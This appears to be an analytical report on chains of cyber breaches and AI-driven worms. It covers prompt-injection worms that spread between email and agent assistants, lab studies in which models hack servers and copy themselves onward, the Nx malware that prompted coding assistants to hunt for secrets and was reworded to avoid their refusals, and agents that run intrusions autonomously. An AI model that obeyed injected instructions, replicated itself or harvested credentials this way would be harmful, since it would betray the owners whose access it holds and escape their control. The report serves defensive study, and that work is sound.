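Worm writers knew early on that having more routes helps a worm spread. Nimda, released in September 2001, spread in at least five ways, including by email, through shared folders and through the back doors that Code Red II had left on its victims. The use of those back doors was a small example of a compounding breach, since one worm's break-ins gave another a way in. Email carried Nimda past firewalls that had kept Code Red out. But Nimda's author had chosen its routes in advance, so once defenders had closed them, the worm could not find new ones.

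### Worms that pass between AI assistants

Language models have made two new kinds of worm possible, and researchers have built both in laboratories. One kind is a piece of text that infects AI assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with AI email assistants. An assistant that read the text while handling mail would copy it into its own outgoing messages, where the next assistant would read it.

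More recent experiments use larger groups of agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated assistants shared files and other items, and one planted item infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the worm was still spreading in 65 of 69 runs when the simulation ended, so its full reach is unknown. Copying was imperfect, as infected agents often kept pursuing the worm's goal but reworded the instruction to pass the worm on.

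*AgentWorm* (2026) extends such measurements to a whole population, using an epidemic model with recovery. Each infected agent contacts five others per round, and operators clean up 5% of infected agents per round. With the most compliant AI model, the worm succeeded in 84% of contacts, so each infected agent initially caused 4.2 new infections per round, and nearly all of the simulated population was infected in seven or eight rounds. With the most cautious model, it succeeded in only 40% of contacts, but the infection still settled at about 95% of agents because cleaning 5% per round was far too slow to keep up. These projections treat all agents as equally connected, whereas in *Share-Borne AI Virus* a few agents did most of the spreading, so which agents are infected first probably matters a good deal.

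*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) argues that no patch can remove the weakness, since these worms exploit the assistant's habit of following instructions, which is also what makes it useful. Operators can still limit what an assistant may send and to whom. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), existing worms of this type work only on the agent software they were written for, a limit much like Code Red's.

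### Worms that use a model to break in

In the other kind of worm, the model is the attacker. It breaks into a computer and copies itself there, and the copy searches for another computer to attack.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, describes tests in which models attacked a web server with one planted flaw. The model had to get in, find a login, copy a language model and its supporting software across, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model that runs on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), completed every step in 33% of runs. Among commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. The commercial models copied a downloadable Qwen model instead of themselves because they had no access to their own files. These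 rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which for some models were more than half.

The team also released Qwen3.6-27B on a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one initial instruction, it copied itself three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw at each step. This was a single demonstration, and such chains are fragile. In a separate test with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one try per step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. But a worm can try again. At a 19% success rate, an outbreak dies out unless each copy makes more than five attempts on average before someone removes it, while at 81%, two attempts are enough to keep it going.

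Air and colleagues made the targets easy to break into. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences and a login stored where the intruder would find it, and the prompt named the machine to attack. The target also needed a GPU big enough to run the model, and few servers on the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would be the main obstacle for a real worm.

Guan and colleagues largely got around that obstacle. Their worm used a model released in 2025 that could run on a single GPU, and copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to copies that had one. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 Linux and Windows machines, including small connected devices, and planted known software flaws and common security lapses such as default passwords. Over 15 seven-day runs with no human help, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average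 and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. Only 44% of its break-in attempts worked, and most failed because the model picked a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* argues that modern security products, which the network lacked, could have detected those failures, but adds that real criminals would conceal their worm. All the copies also shared one pool of GPUs, so the timings may overstate the worm's speed. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

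### Would a different route at each target remove the ceiling?

In the logistic model, a worm can infect at most the machines that have the one flaw it uses. A worm that works out a fresh attack for each machine can reach any machine with a weakness it is able to exploit. That is a much larger group, and it is harder to shrink because installing a patch closes only one way in. Some weaknesses, such as careless configuration, have no patch at all. Guan and colleagues' worm did about as well against careless configuration (55%, with each target weighted equally) as against published software flaws (52%).

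The worm described by Air and colleagues would spread far more slowly than Slammer, which needed a fraction of a second per attempt. They put the time for each copy of their worm at 30 to 60 minutes. If a third of attempts succeed, each infected machine infects another every hour and a half to three hours, and the total doubles every one to two hours. At that rate, one infected machine would become a million in one to two days. That would still be too fast for most companies, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before an intrusion is discovered.

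The calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets that the worm can find without searching, and the best experiment so far does not support it. Guan and colleagues' worm took a week to reach 20 machines. Its growth was roughly linear at first, so extra copies did not speed it up in proportion, whereas the logistic model predicts doubling. The network of 33 machines may have been too small to show exponential growth, or the same few difficult machines may have held up the copies. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for a worm on the open internet.

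An adaptive worm can also gain new targets as flaws become public, whereas a fixed worm's targets only dwindle as owners patch. Guan and colleagues' worm could read newly published security notices. It took over three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could outpace most organisations' patching.

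A worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested would be able to infect far more machines than earlier worms could, though it would spread more slowly. The laboratory results don't show how many more, because every machine on the test network had at least one vulnerability that the worm could in principle use, and nothing on the network was trying to detect the worm.

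## Which chains of breaches since 2025 can be traced from one victim to the next?

Investigators have traced several recent chains of breaches, though rarely from end to end. Proving a link takes evidence that an intruder took a particular credential from one victim and that somebody used it at the next. Without that evidence, a link can only be inferred from matching dates, tools or targets.

### Salesloft Drift

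Drift, an AI chat tool made by Salesloft, held a token from each customer, so anyone who broke into it could enter many accounts at once. Attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts.

Mandiant found that the intruders had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025, months before the thefts (The Hacker News, 2025). They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's account at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how anyone got into the GitHub account. If the intruders used a password stolen elsewhere, Salesloft was itself a follow-on victim and the real seed breach is unknown.

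From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy records from one company's Salesforce account after another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they then searched the records for Amazon keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. The researchers, who work for Google, think the thieves mainly wanted credentials. Sales and support records probably contain credentials because customers paste them into requests for help.

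Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, but that didn't cover every service Drift was connected to. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens too.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Twenty-two companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The true number is probably in between, because the larger figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the smaller one leaves out any that did not disclose a breach.

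One confirmed victim was Cloudflare, which provides security and hosting services for websites. It searched the records stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which programs use to control its services. The thieves could have used these tokens in further attacks, but Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

The best candidate for a further link is Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Intruders began probing Salesforce customers with stolen Gainsight tokens on 23 October 2025, and larger waves of break-ins started on 8 November. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, dates the end of the exposure to 19 November. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce environments. The evidence for a connection to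 Drift is that the intruders' software carried the same identifying label in both campaigns (The Hacker News, 2025). This suggests the same people or a shared tool, though labels are easy to copy. It doesn't show that anything stolen through Drift was used to break into Gainsight, so this link is only inferred.

### Nx and the victims' own AI assistants

Nx is a free tool for managing large software projects. Its developers publish it on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. On 21 August 2025 they added an automated check with a flaw, which somebody pointed out on X about six hours later. The developers removed the check the next day, but outdated copies of the code still contained it. On 24 August an attacker used one of those copies to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm, and on 26 August released poisoned versions. The dates come from the Nx team's advisory, reproduced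 in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), whose title uses the name the attacker gave the stolen files, gives a different account, dating the attack to mid-September and saying it began with phishing. The Nx team's version is much better supported, because the team found the attacker's steps in GitHub's logs and then reproduced the attack. Okta may have confused the attack with the Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in mid-September.

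Accounts also differ slightly on how long the poisoned versions were available. The Nx team says four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five, counting from the same minute. According to the advisory's timeline, npm removed most of them after 4 hours and 12 minutes but did not remove two lesser-known packages until almost 12 hours after their release.

Nx is installed about six million times a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's postmortem. At that rate, it would have been installed roughly 150,000 times in four hours, though many of those installations would have been by automated systems or would have fetched an older version. Some victims had never chosen to use Nx. An add-on for a popular code editor fetched the newest version of Nx whenever the editor started, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware.

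The malware collected passwords, keys and tokens and posted them in new public folders on the victims' own GitHub accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported 2,349 leaked credentials. The files were only lightly scrambled, so anyone who found them could read them. GitHub began hiding them after about ten and a half hours. *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (McCarty, 2025) describes a second phase, in which attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public.

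Nx became well known because the malware also used AI. It checked each computer for the AI coding assistants Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Q (Amazon), and prompted any it found to list files likely to contain secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools. The method was unreliable because the assistants sometimes refused. McCarty told Okta that the poisoned packages contained at least four versions of the prompt, because the attacker kept rewriting it to get fuller and faster results and to avoid refusals. The malware also contained ordinary code that collected tokens without AI, so AI was useful to the attacker but not essential.

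AI assistants may be valuable to attackers because they already have permission to read their owners' files. The security firm Socket points out in The Hacker News (2026) that a program that can run an assistant gets all of the assistant's access. A plain-English request is also harder for security software to recognise as malicious than a list of commands.

### From one developer's token to a whole company

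The best-traced follow-on breach from the Nx compromise hit a company that hired Mandiant. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes it without naming the company or giving exact dates. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx add-on, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Later that day, somebody used the token to get into the company's GitHub account.

Two days after the theft, a group that Google calls UNC6426 started using the access to look for more credentials. It found some belonging to the company's automated build system, which had standing permission to make changes in the company's Amazon account. On the third day the group used that permission to make itself an administrator. It then copied files, shut down servers and databases in use by the business, and published all of the company's private code. The company noticed the same day and quickly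 shut the group out.

Investigators proved this link by following a single token from the poisoned Nx package to the damage. Google attributes the first use of the token to the unknown attackers who poisoned Nx and the later steps to UNC6426, without saying whether they were the same people. They need not have been, because the malware had put the token on a public page, where strangers could find it and use it for further breaches.

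The report's detailed account gives AI a much smaller part than its summary does. The summary says that attackers used language models to automate the theft of credentials and to get from a developer's computer to full control of the cloud account. In the detailed account, the malware tried to use an AI assistant to search for files at the very beginning, and every step after the theft of the token relied on ordinary tools. The damaging steps were possible because the company had given its build system overly broad permissions.

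### Shai-Hulud

Three weeks after the Nx breach, a worm appeared on npm. Researchers called it Shai-Hulud because it posted stolen credentials under that name. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm steals the credentials on that computer. If those credentials allow publishing other packages, it infects those as well, and anyone who installs them may pass it on. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 16 September that it had infected at least 187 packages, briefly including some from CrowdStrike.

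Datadog Security Labs says the attackers started the Shai-Hulud worm with tokens that had leaked through Nx and that their owners had not replaced, and that the same group was believed to be behind both attacks. Use of the leaked tokens would make Shai-Hulud part of the Nx cascade whoever was responsible, but it would be weak evidence that the same group was behind both, because the tokens had been on public pages. Datadog gives no example of a particular token stolen through Nx and used to start the worm, so the link between the two attacks is inferred.

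Within an outbreak the links are much firmer, because researchers could read the worm's code and see how one infected package led to another, but they are still hard to count. CyberScoop reported that a new version, released over three days in November 2025, infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories, or code folders, in under 24 hours. The repository count overstates the number of victims because the worm itself creates repositories to hold what it steals, and the affected accounts numbered in the hundreds. The package count also overstates it, because one developer may publish dozens of packages.

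The outbreaks did not grow steadily. At the end of December 2025, Aikido, a security firm that discovered several of them, found a new strain that had hardly spread, and its researchers thought they might have caught the attackers testing it. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists two campaigns in April 2026, two waves in May that it attributes to TeamPCP, and an attack on 1 June that compromised at least 32 packages published by Red Hat, a software company. In one of the May waves, an attacker used a single developer's account to publish 639 malicious versions in an hour, but npm's defenders stopped it quickly.

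On 12 May, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, which let anyone start an outbreak. Unit 42 says imitators have made it harder to tell which attacks are TeamPCP's. In ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen describes four packages, uploaded within an hour of one another after a gap of 111 days, that carried the same malicious code as the 639 versions. They got past a scanner that npm had introduced during that gap.

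A later variant, ChainDrop, spread much further a year after the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. Aikido counted 1,381 infected versions of at least 868 npm packages, the most packages of any Shai-Hulud outbreak described here. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, therefore overstates the number of packages. It is unclear whether ChainDrop used credentials from earlier outbreaks. If it used only the public code, it was a new seed breach and not a continuation of the old cascade.

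### TeamPCP's campaign

TeamPCP's break-in at Trivy in March 2026 led to breaches at the European Commission and probably at LiteLLM. *TeamPCP* (2026), a report by the security firm Dream, follows the campaign from Trivy into software from Checkmarx, another maker of security tools for programmers, and counts at least 66 npm packages infected by CanisterWorm, a worm that the group released. Each step from one victim to the next took hours or days, but Dream found that a server used in the Checkmarx attack had been ready for nine months.

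The campaign spread as far as it did largely because Checkmarx's tools, like Trivy, run inside build systems full of credentials. Hartman traces the whole March chain to the one credential that Trivy's developers had missed.

The evidence for the links to the Commission and to LiteLLM is strong but circumstantial. Dream treats the attack on Checkmarx as part of the same cascade, but a shared attacker is not enough to establish that.

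TeamPCP was responsible for attacks in both March and May, but its attack on TanStack in May may have started a new chain. Akamai reports that on 11 May the group hijacked the process that releases TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript packages, and that the malware spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, a French AI developer, and UiPath, which sells automation software. Unit 42 says that one of the two May waves began without any stolen credential, which fits Akamai's description of TanStack, so the group may have needed nothing from its March victims to get in.

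Partners handled some of the extortion. Dream says that TeamPCP works with LAPSUS$, an extortion group, and ShinyHunters published the Commission's data. Akamai's coverage of the campaign also mentions Vect, a ransomware gang. Passing stolen data to an extortionist doesn't by itself add a victim, but it increases the harm to existing ones and gives people who never broke into Trivy a reason to keep searching the data stolen through it.

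AI companies were mostly targets in this campaign. LiteLLM and the Mistral packages are both used to build AI products. The links from Trivy to the Commission and to LiteLLM needed only a stolen credential and an automatic software update, so AI was not essential to either, though it may have helped the attackers with other parts of the work.

### Context.ai and Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, announced a breach that had begun at Context.ai, which made an AI office assistant. A Context.ai employee had downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox in February. According to a timeline compiled by the security vendor Securonix (2026), the scripts infected the computer with Lumma, the infostealer that police and Microsoft had disrupted the year before.

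In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its Amazon account and blocked their access. It did not yet realise that the intruder had also taken tokens that let its office assistant into users' Google accounts. One token gave access to an account in Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Trend Micro, the attackers used that account to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they could read settings that some customers had stored for their projects. Such settings often include passwords and keys for other services.

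Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, about two months after the infection. The same day, somebody using the name ShinyHunters offered stolen Vercel data for sale. Vercel named Context.ai as the source, and Context.ai confirmed that an attacker had used one of its users' tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

The next step, from Vercel to its customers, is less certain. Vercel described the affected group as limited and, by 24 April, had found a small number of additional accounts. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* reports that Vercel also found a separate set of customer accounts with signs of compromise that did not seem to come from its systems, so not every compromised Vercel customer can be assumed to belong to this chain.

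Like Trivy's developers, Context.ai closed the access it knew about but missed another credential. At Salesloft, the email tokens stayed valid for eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked, although the only known use of the email tokens came before then.

### The links compared

The table lists the main links in these chains. Except where noted, the delay is the time from the theft or release that made the next breach possible to the first sign of that breach.

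| Link | What the thieves took | Delay | Known reach | Evidence | AI's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift to its customers | Tokens for Salesforce and email | Unknown; first use on 8 August 2025 | 22 companies confirmed, over 700 possible | Proved | None established |
| Drift thefts to Gainsight | Unknown | 66 days from the last known Drift theft | Over 200 Salesforce environments possible | Inferred from a shared software label | None established |
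| Nx to Mandiant's client | A GitHub token | Same day; full control within 72 hours | One company | Proved | Helpful at most |
| Nx to Shai-Hulud | GitHub and npm tokens | About three weeks | At least 187 packages | Inferred | None established |
| One Shai-Hulud package to the next | Publishing rights | Automatic | Almost 500 packages in November 2025 | Proved from the worm's code | None established |
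| Trivy to the European Commission | An Amazon key | Same day | One breach, up to 71 hosting clients affected | Inferred with high confidence | None established |
| Trivy to LiteLLM | Probably release credentials | Under five days | Unknown | Inferred | None established |
| Context.ai to Vercel | A Google Workspace token | At most about two months | A limited number of customers | Proved | None established |

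Half of the eight links are proved. AI was not essential to any of them. It may have helped with one, the theft at Mandiant's client, where the malware prompted an AI assistant to search for files but could also have found the token with ordinary code. "None established" does not rule out AI use, because malware authors can use a model to draft code or sort stolen files, and a victim's logs would not usually show it.

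AI played a clearer part as a way in, because Drift and Context.ai's office assistant were both AI products that held tokens for their customers' other accounts. An assistant needs permission to read a company's email and sales records, and a thief who breaks into the assistant's maker gets that permission for every customer at once. The same is true of any connected product, but companies are now giving this kind of access to many new AI tools.

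The delays range from hours to more than two months, but the longest chains may never appear in a table like this. Google Cloud describes a case in late 2025 in which intruders used Amazon keys that had probably leaked three years earlier in a breach at a company that stores passwords.

### Do these chains feed themselves?

Group-IB, a security company, thinks supply-chain attacks have become a single system in which one breach supplies the next. Its announcement of the *High-Tech Crime Trends Report 2026* (KBI.Media, 2026) describes "unified ecosystems of compromised trust, access, and data", in which phishing, theft of access and ransomware are often steps in one process and a single compromise can reach thousands of victims. Group-IB adds that AI is making the attacks cheaper, faster and harder to detect. According to *Cybercriminals turn supply chain breaches into a self-sustaining attack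 cycle* (The Mainstream, 2026), the company calls the cycle "self-reinforcing" and gives Shai-Hulud and the Salesloft breach as examples.

The table partly supports this. Thieves searched the Salesforce records for credentials, strangers may have used the tokens that Nx exposed, and TeamPCP's thefts led to extortion by other groups. "Self-reinforcing" is a stronger claim, because it implies that each breach leads, on average, to at least one more. Below that rate, the chains shrink and die out unless attackers keep starting new ones.

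Famous cases can't show how often one breach leads to another, because they became famous by spreading. If a thief steals a company's passwords and never uses them, there is no chain to trace. Even the famous chains usually weakened after their first big step. Salesloft's breach reached at least 22 companies, but the table includes no proven case of records from one of those companies being used to breach another. At Cloudflare, the tokens apparently went unused. Shai-Hulud is the main exception because it spread from package to package through many packages, but each outbreak ended and someone had to start the next.

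Google Cloud reports on a broader sample of breaches, drawn from cases Mandiant handled in large cloud and online-software environments in the second half of 2025. Intruders got in through a third party the victim trusted in 21% of cases, through poisoned software in 3% and with stolen credentials in another 21%. So at most about 45% of these breaches were follow-on breaches by one of these routes. The true share is probably lower, because some of the stolen credentials must have come from the victims themselves.

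If the total number of breaches is steady, the average number of follow-on breaches that each breach causes (R) equals the share of breaches that are follow-ons, because each follow-on has one direct source. That would put R at 0.45 or less. If the total is growing, R is that share multiplied by the growth factor from one generation of breaches to the next. For R to reach 1, breaches would have to more than double with each generation, which would be hard to miss when the delay between links is days to months.

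This estimate is weak because Mandiant's clients are not typical companies, and because another 29% of the cases began with phishing by phone or email, some of which may have relied on stolen records. Counting all of those as follow-on breaches would raise the share to 74%, and R could then reach 1 with growth of about a third per generation. The average also hides big differences, since most victims pass a breach to nobody while one supplier can pass it to dozens of companies.

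Google Cloud also found that in 5% of the cases the intruders used the victim's cloud systems to support attacks on others, such as by sending fraudulent text messages. This is a direct sign of one breach leading to another, but the figure excludes anything the intruders later did with stolen data.

In its announcement, Group-IB also reports finding 263 offers on the dark web in 2025 to sell access to companies in Asia and the Pacific. These offers show that there is a market for stolen access, but a single year's count cannot show whether it is growing or how many buyers went on to attack someone else.

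An attack may also make later ones easier by leaving behind code that others can reuse, as with the Shai-Hulud worm. Defenders stopped each outbreak and removed the infected packages, but after May 2026 anyone could copy the worm's code. Nobody can revoke published code, so the number of outbreaks could keep rising even if each one dies out.

The claim that AI enables such breaches has the least support in these cases. Only the Nx attack has a documented use of AI, and the assistants were unreliable enough that the attacker rewrote the request at least three times.

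## Which steps of a follow-on attack do AI agents now carry out?

AI played little part in the chains traced above, but most of them began before autumn 2026, when investigators started reporting break-ins that AI agents had largely carried out. An attacker must do six jobs between one theft and the next attack, and only some of them have ever needed skill.

| Step | What it took without AI |
|---|---|
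| Sort the loot | A simple program for passwords and keys, which have recognisable formats; for emails and contracts, people to read them |
| Test what still works | A simple program |
| Choose targets | Judgement about who has money or secrets and who is poorly defended |
| Break in | Almost no skill with a working login; a specialist without one |
| Move through the network | An experienced intruder, because every network is different |
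| Turn access into money | Buyers, negotiators and money launderers |

Breaking in without a login and navigating an unfamiliar network took the rarest skills. Attackers who lacked those skills had to buy access from a broker or give up. Reading the stolen data took more patience than talent, but there was usually too much of it to read.

### Sorting and testing the loot

Criminals can automate much of this without AI. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, described such a campaign in 2026 and mentioned no use of AI by the thieves. The thieves used React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used set of tools for building websites. Their scripts broke into 766 servers within 24 hours and copied the credentials on them, without human direction once a vulnerable server had been found. Another program displayed the stolen credentials by victim and counted each kind.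 Talos could study them because the thieves had left one copy of that program open to anyone on the internet. The thieves took database logins from about 92% of the servers, private keys for signing in to other servers from 78%, Amazon keys from 26%, keys to a payment service from 11% and GitHub tokens from 9%.

React2Keys, a campaign that used the same flaw, had its main run from 9 to 19 November 2026. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* counts more than 50,000 credentials stolen from over 19,000 victims, and links the thefts to more than 400 organisations. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the researchers worked from the attacker's records, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. Access to those records makes the counts more reliable than most, though CloudSEK sells protection against this kind of theft. The attacker's software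 estimated the value of each credential and tested the most valuable first. In one case, a single stolen credential gave access to the system where a company kept all its secrets, and the attacker took everything in it.

The two campaigns allow a rough comparison of automation with and without AI. React2Keys broke into about 1,900 servers a day, two and a half times as many as the scripts that Talos studied, and took about 2.6 credentials from each. The scripts took at least 2.2 per server, adding up the five kinds of credential that Talos counted. The newer campaign therefore reached more servers but took hardly more from each. The two firms may have counted differently, and an attacker can also reach more servers without AI by renting or stealing more computers.

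It is also unclear whether a model did the sorting. CloudSEK calls the campaign "AI-powered", but IntelFusions, in its step-by-step account, does not attribute the scoring or testing of credentials to a model. A short list of rules could do both, since a payment key is worth more than the password to a test database. React2Keys is therefore good evidence that thieves have automated these two steps, but only weak evidence that they needed AI to do it. Its follow-on breaches may also not have happened yet, since Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reports that the attacker was stockpiling the valuable credentials.

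AI makes more difference when the stolen data consists of documents. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped decide which files to take, then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. A script can find passwords, but it can't judge from a company's accounts how much the company could afford to pay. By March 2026, Microsoft (2026) was listing finding and summarising data among the ways attackers used AI.

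Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believes was working for the Chinese state had used Claude that September to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Inside a victim's network, Claude collected logins, tried them on other systems, worked out what each one gave access to and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the use of stolen logins.

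Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported logins that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. It is a smaller obstacle for credentials than for documents, because a program can test in a second whether a login works but has no such quick test of whether a contract is valuable. But misjudgments matter less to a criminal with thousands of victims to choose from than to a spy who wants one particular document.

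### Choosing targets

Attackers who breach a supplier can go on to target its customers. In October 2026 Microsoft attributed an attack on ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attack let the group misuse application credentials across customers' Microsoft 365 systems, and that it used an AI tool called ARTEX to speed up the work.

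ARTEX is a free program that turns a language model into a hacking agent. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, put it on GitHub in August 2026 and later took it down, saying that criminals had abused it. Copies and a paid version still circulate. An FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and that the number in use is probably much higher. Security testers use such tools too, so not all of the 1,600 belong to criminals.

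According to Microsoft figures quoted in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026), Storm-0940 used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. At that rate, one attempt on every tenant takes about 47 seconds, so an attacker hardly needs to choose targets, because trying them all takes less effort than deciding which to skip.

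Most attempts can then fail without much loss to the attacker. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that most of the group's targeting failed but that the group still gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations. It is unclear how many of those were ConnectWise customers, and the FBI describes the 2,250 only as attempts, so the number of follow-on breaches from ConnectWise is unknown. AI contributed little to the sign-in rate, since credential-stuffing programs have long been able to make thousands of attempts a minute.

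Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for companies' application secrets that someone had mistakenly left in public code. Agents then used those secrets to get into the companies' systems and take further actions there. The companies had exposed the secrets themselves, so these break-ins were not follow-on breaches. But the same agents could search stolen private code just as well, and it probably holds more secrets than code that its owners knew would be public.

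People still chose the targets in the more careful campaigns. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers picked 30 organisations and left Claude to work out how to get into them.

### Breaking in

A thief with a working login needs no skill to use it, so AI adds most to break-ins where the attacker has no login. Amazon documented a Russian-speaking hacker of limited skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in 55 countries. TechBriefly (2026) reports that this took five weeks and would previously have required a larger and more capable team. At about 17 firewalls a day, the hacker was far slower than the scripts that compromised 766 servers in a day. The two attacked different equipment, so the comparison is imperfect, but AI seems to have made this hacker more capable rather than faster, which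 suggests that victim counts are a poor measure of what AI contributes.

Six months later, Google reported a case with both. A criminal, probably after money, broke into one organisation's cloud account and built an attack system there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The system scanned for other victims and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). It fixed its own technical problems and kept changing the internet addresses it used, without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses. The attack was partly scripted, since the system scanned and collected by following playbooks prepared beforehand. The agent took over the job of the person who watches a script and repairs it when it breaks.

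In that September report, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. By 16 November it had seen one, which it describes in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto (2026) summarises this main finding in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Several AI agents, using both commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines, watched for new patches to widely used software, inferred the flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google's analysts believe that no human took part at any stage of the intrusions. The system also deleted the back doors that rival attackers had left on its victims' servers. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

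People had still built the system and supplied it with keys to AI services, and presumably someone decided that French websites were worth attacking. The break-ins were also seed breaches, because the system exploited software flaws rather than anything stolen from an earlier victim. Google's finding is therefore more relevant to how many cascades start than to how far each one spreads. Automation also made the hackers more conspicuous, because their tools left plenty of traces for investigators.

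AI-written exploits often fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. These failures matter little to an attacker who can test exploits automatically, but an amateur may waste hours on one that fails.

### Moving through the network

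This step has the most detailed evidence of an attack adapting to its surroundings. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform made for authorised security testing. About seven minutes after the first command investigators could recover, the attackers were reading subscriber records with names, addresses and phone numbers. They also planted back doors on three more of the provider's servers within 13 minutes.

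The attack's response to failures is more informative than its speed. When a database login failed, the attack continued with other accounts and settings. When the servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, a relay through another machine was running within minutes. Several of these tasks overlapped, which would be hard for one person typing commands. Microsoft linked the attack to a CyberStrikeAI control panel but could not say how the operator and the AI had divided the work, because the traces on a victim's servers do not show who or what decided on each command.

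All three servers belonged to the same provider, so the 13 minutes measure how quickly one breach grew. The subscribers may be the next victims, because their records would make a fraudulent call claiming to be from their internet provider much more convincing.

Microsoft also reported several cases in which Storm-0940, working with ARTEX, went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. The FBI repeated the figure in its November alert, apparently from published research, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, also reports the bureau's view that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. The group that entered a company with a GitHub token stolen through Nx took three days to make itself an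 administrator. That comparison is weak evidence because it relies on one case, the victims had different defences, and the three-hour figure describes the quickest intrusions.

Withdrawing one tool does not stop this kind of attack for long. CyberStrikeAI's owner withdrew the free version in November after criminals abused it, but by then the operator behind the attack on the internet provider had switched to a renamed copy of ARTEX.

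### Turning access into money

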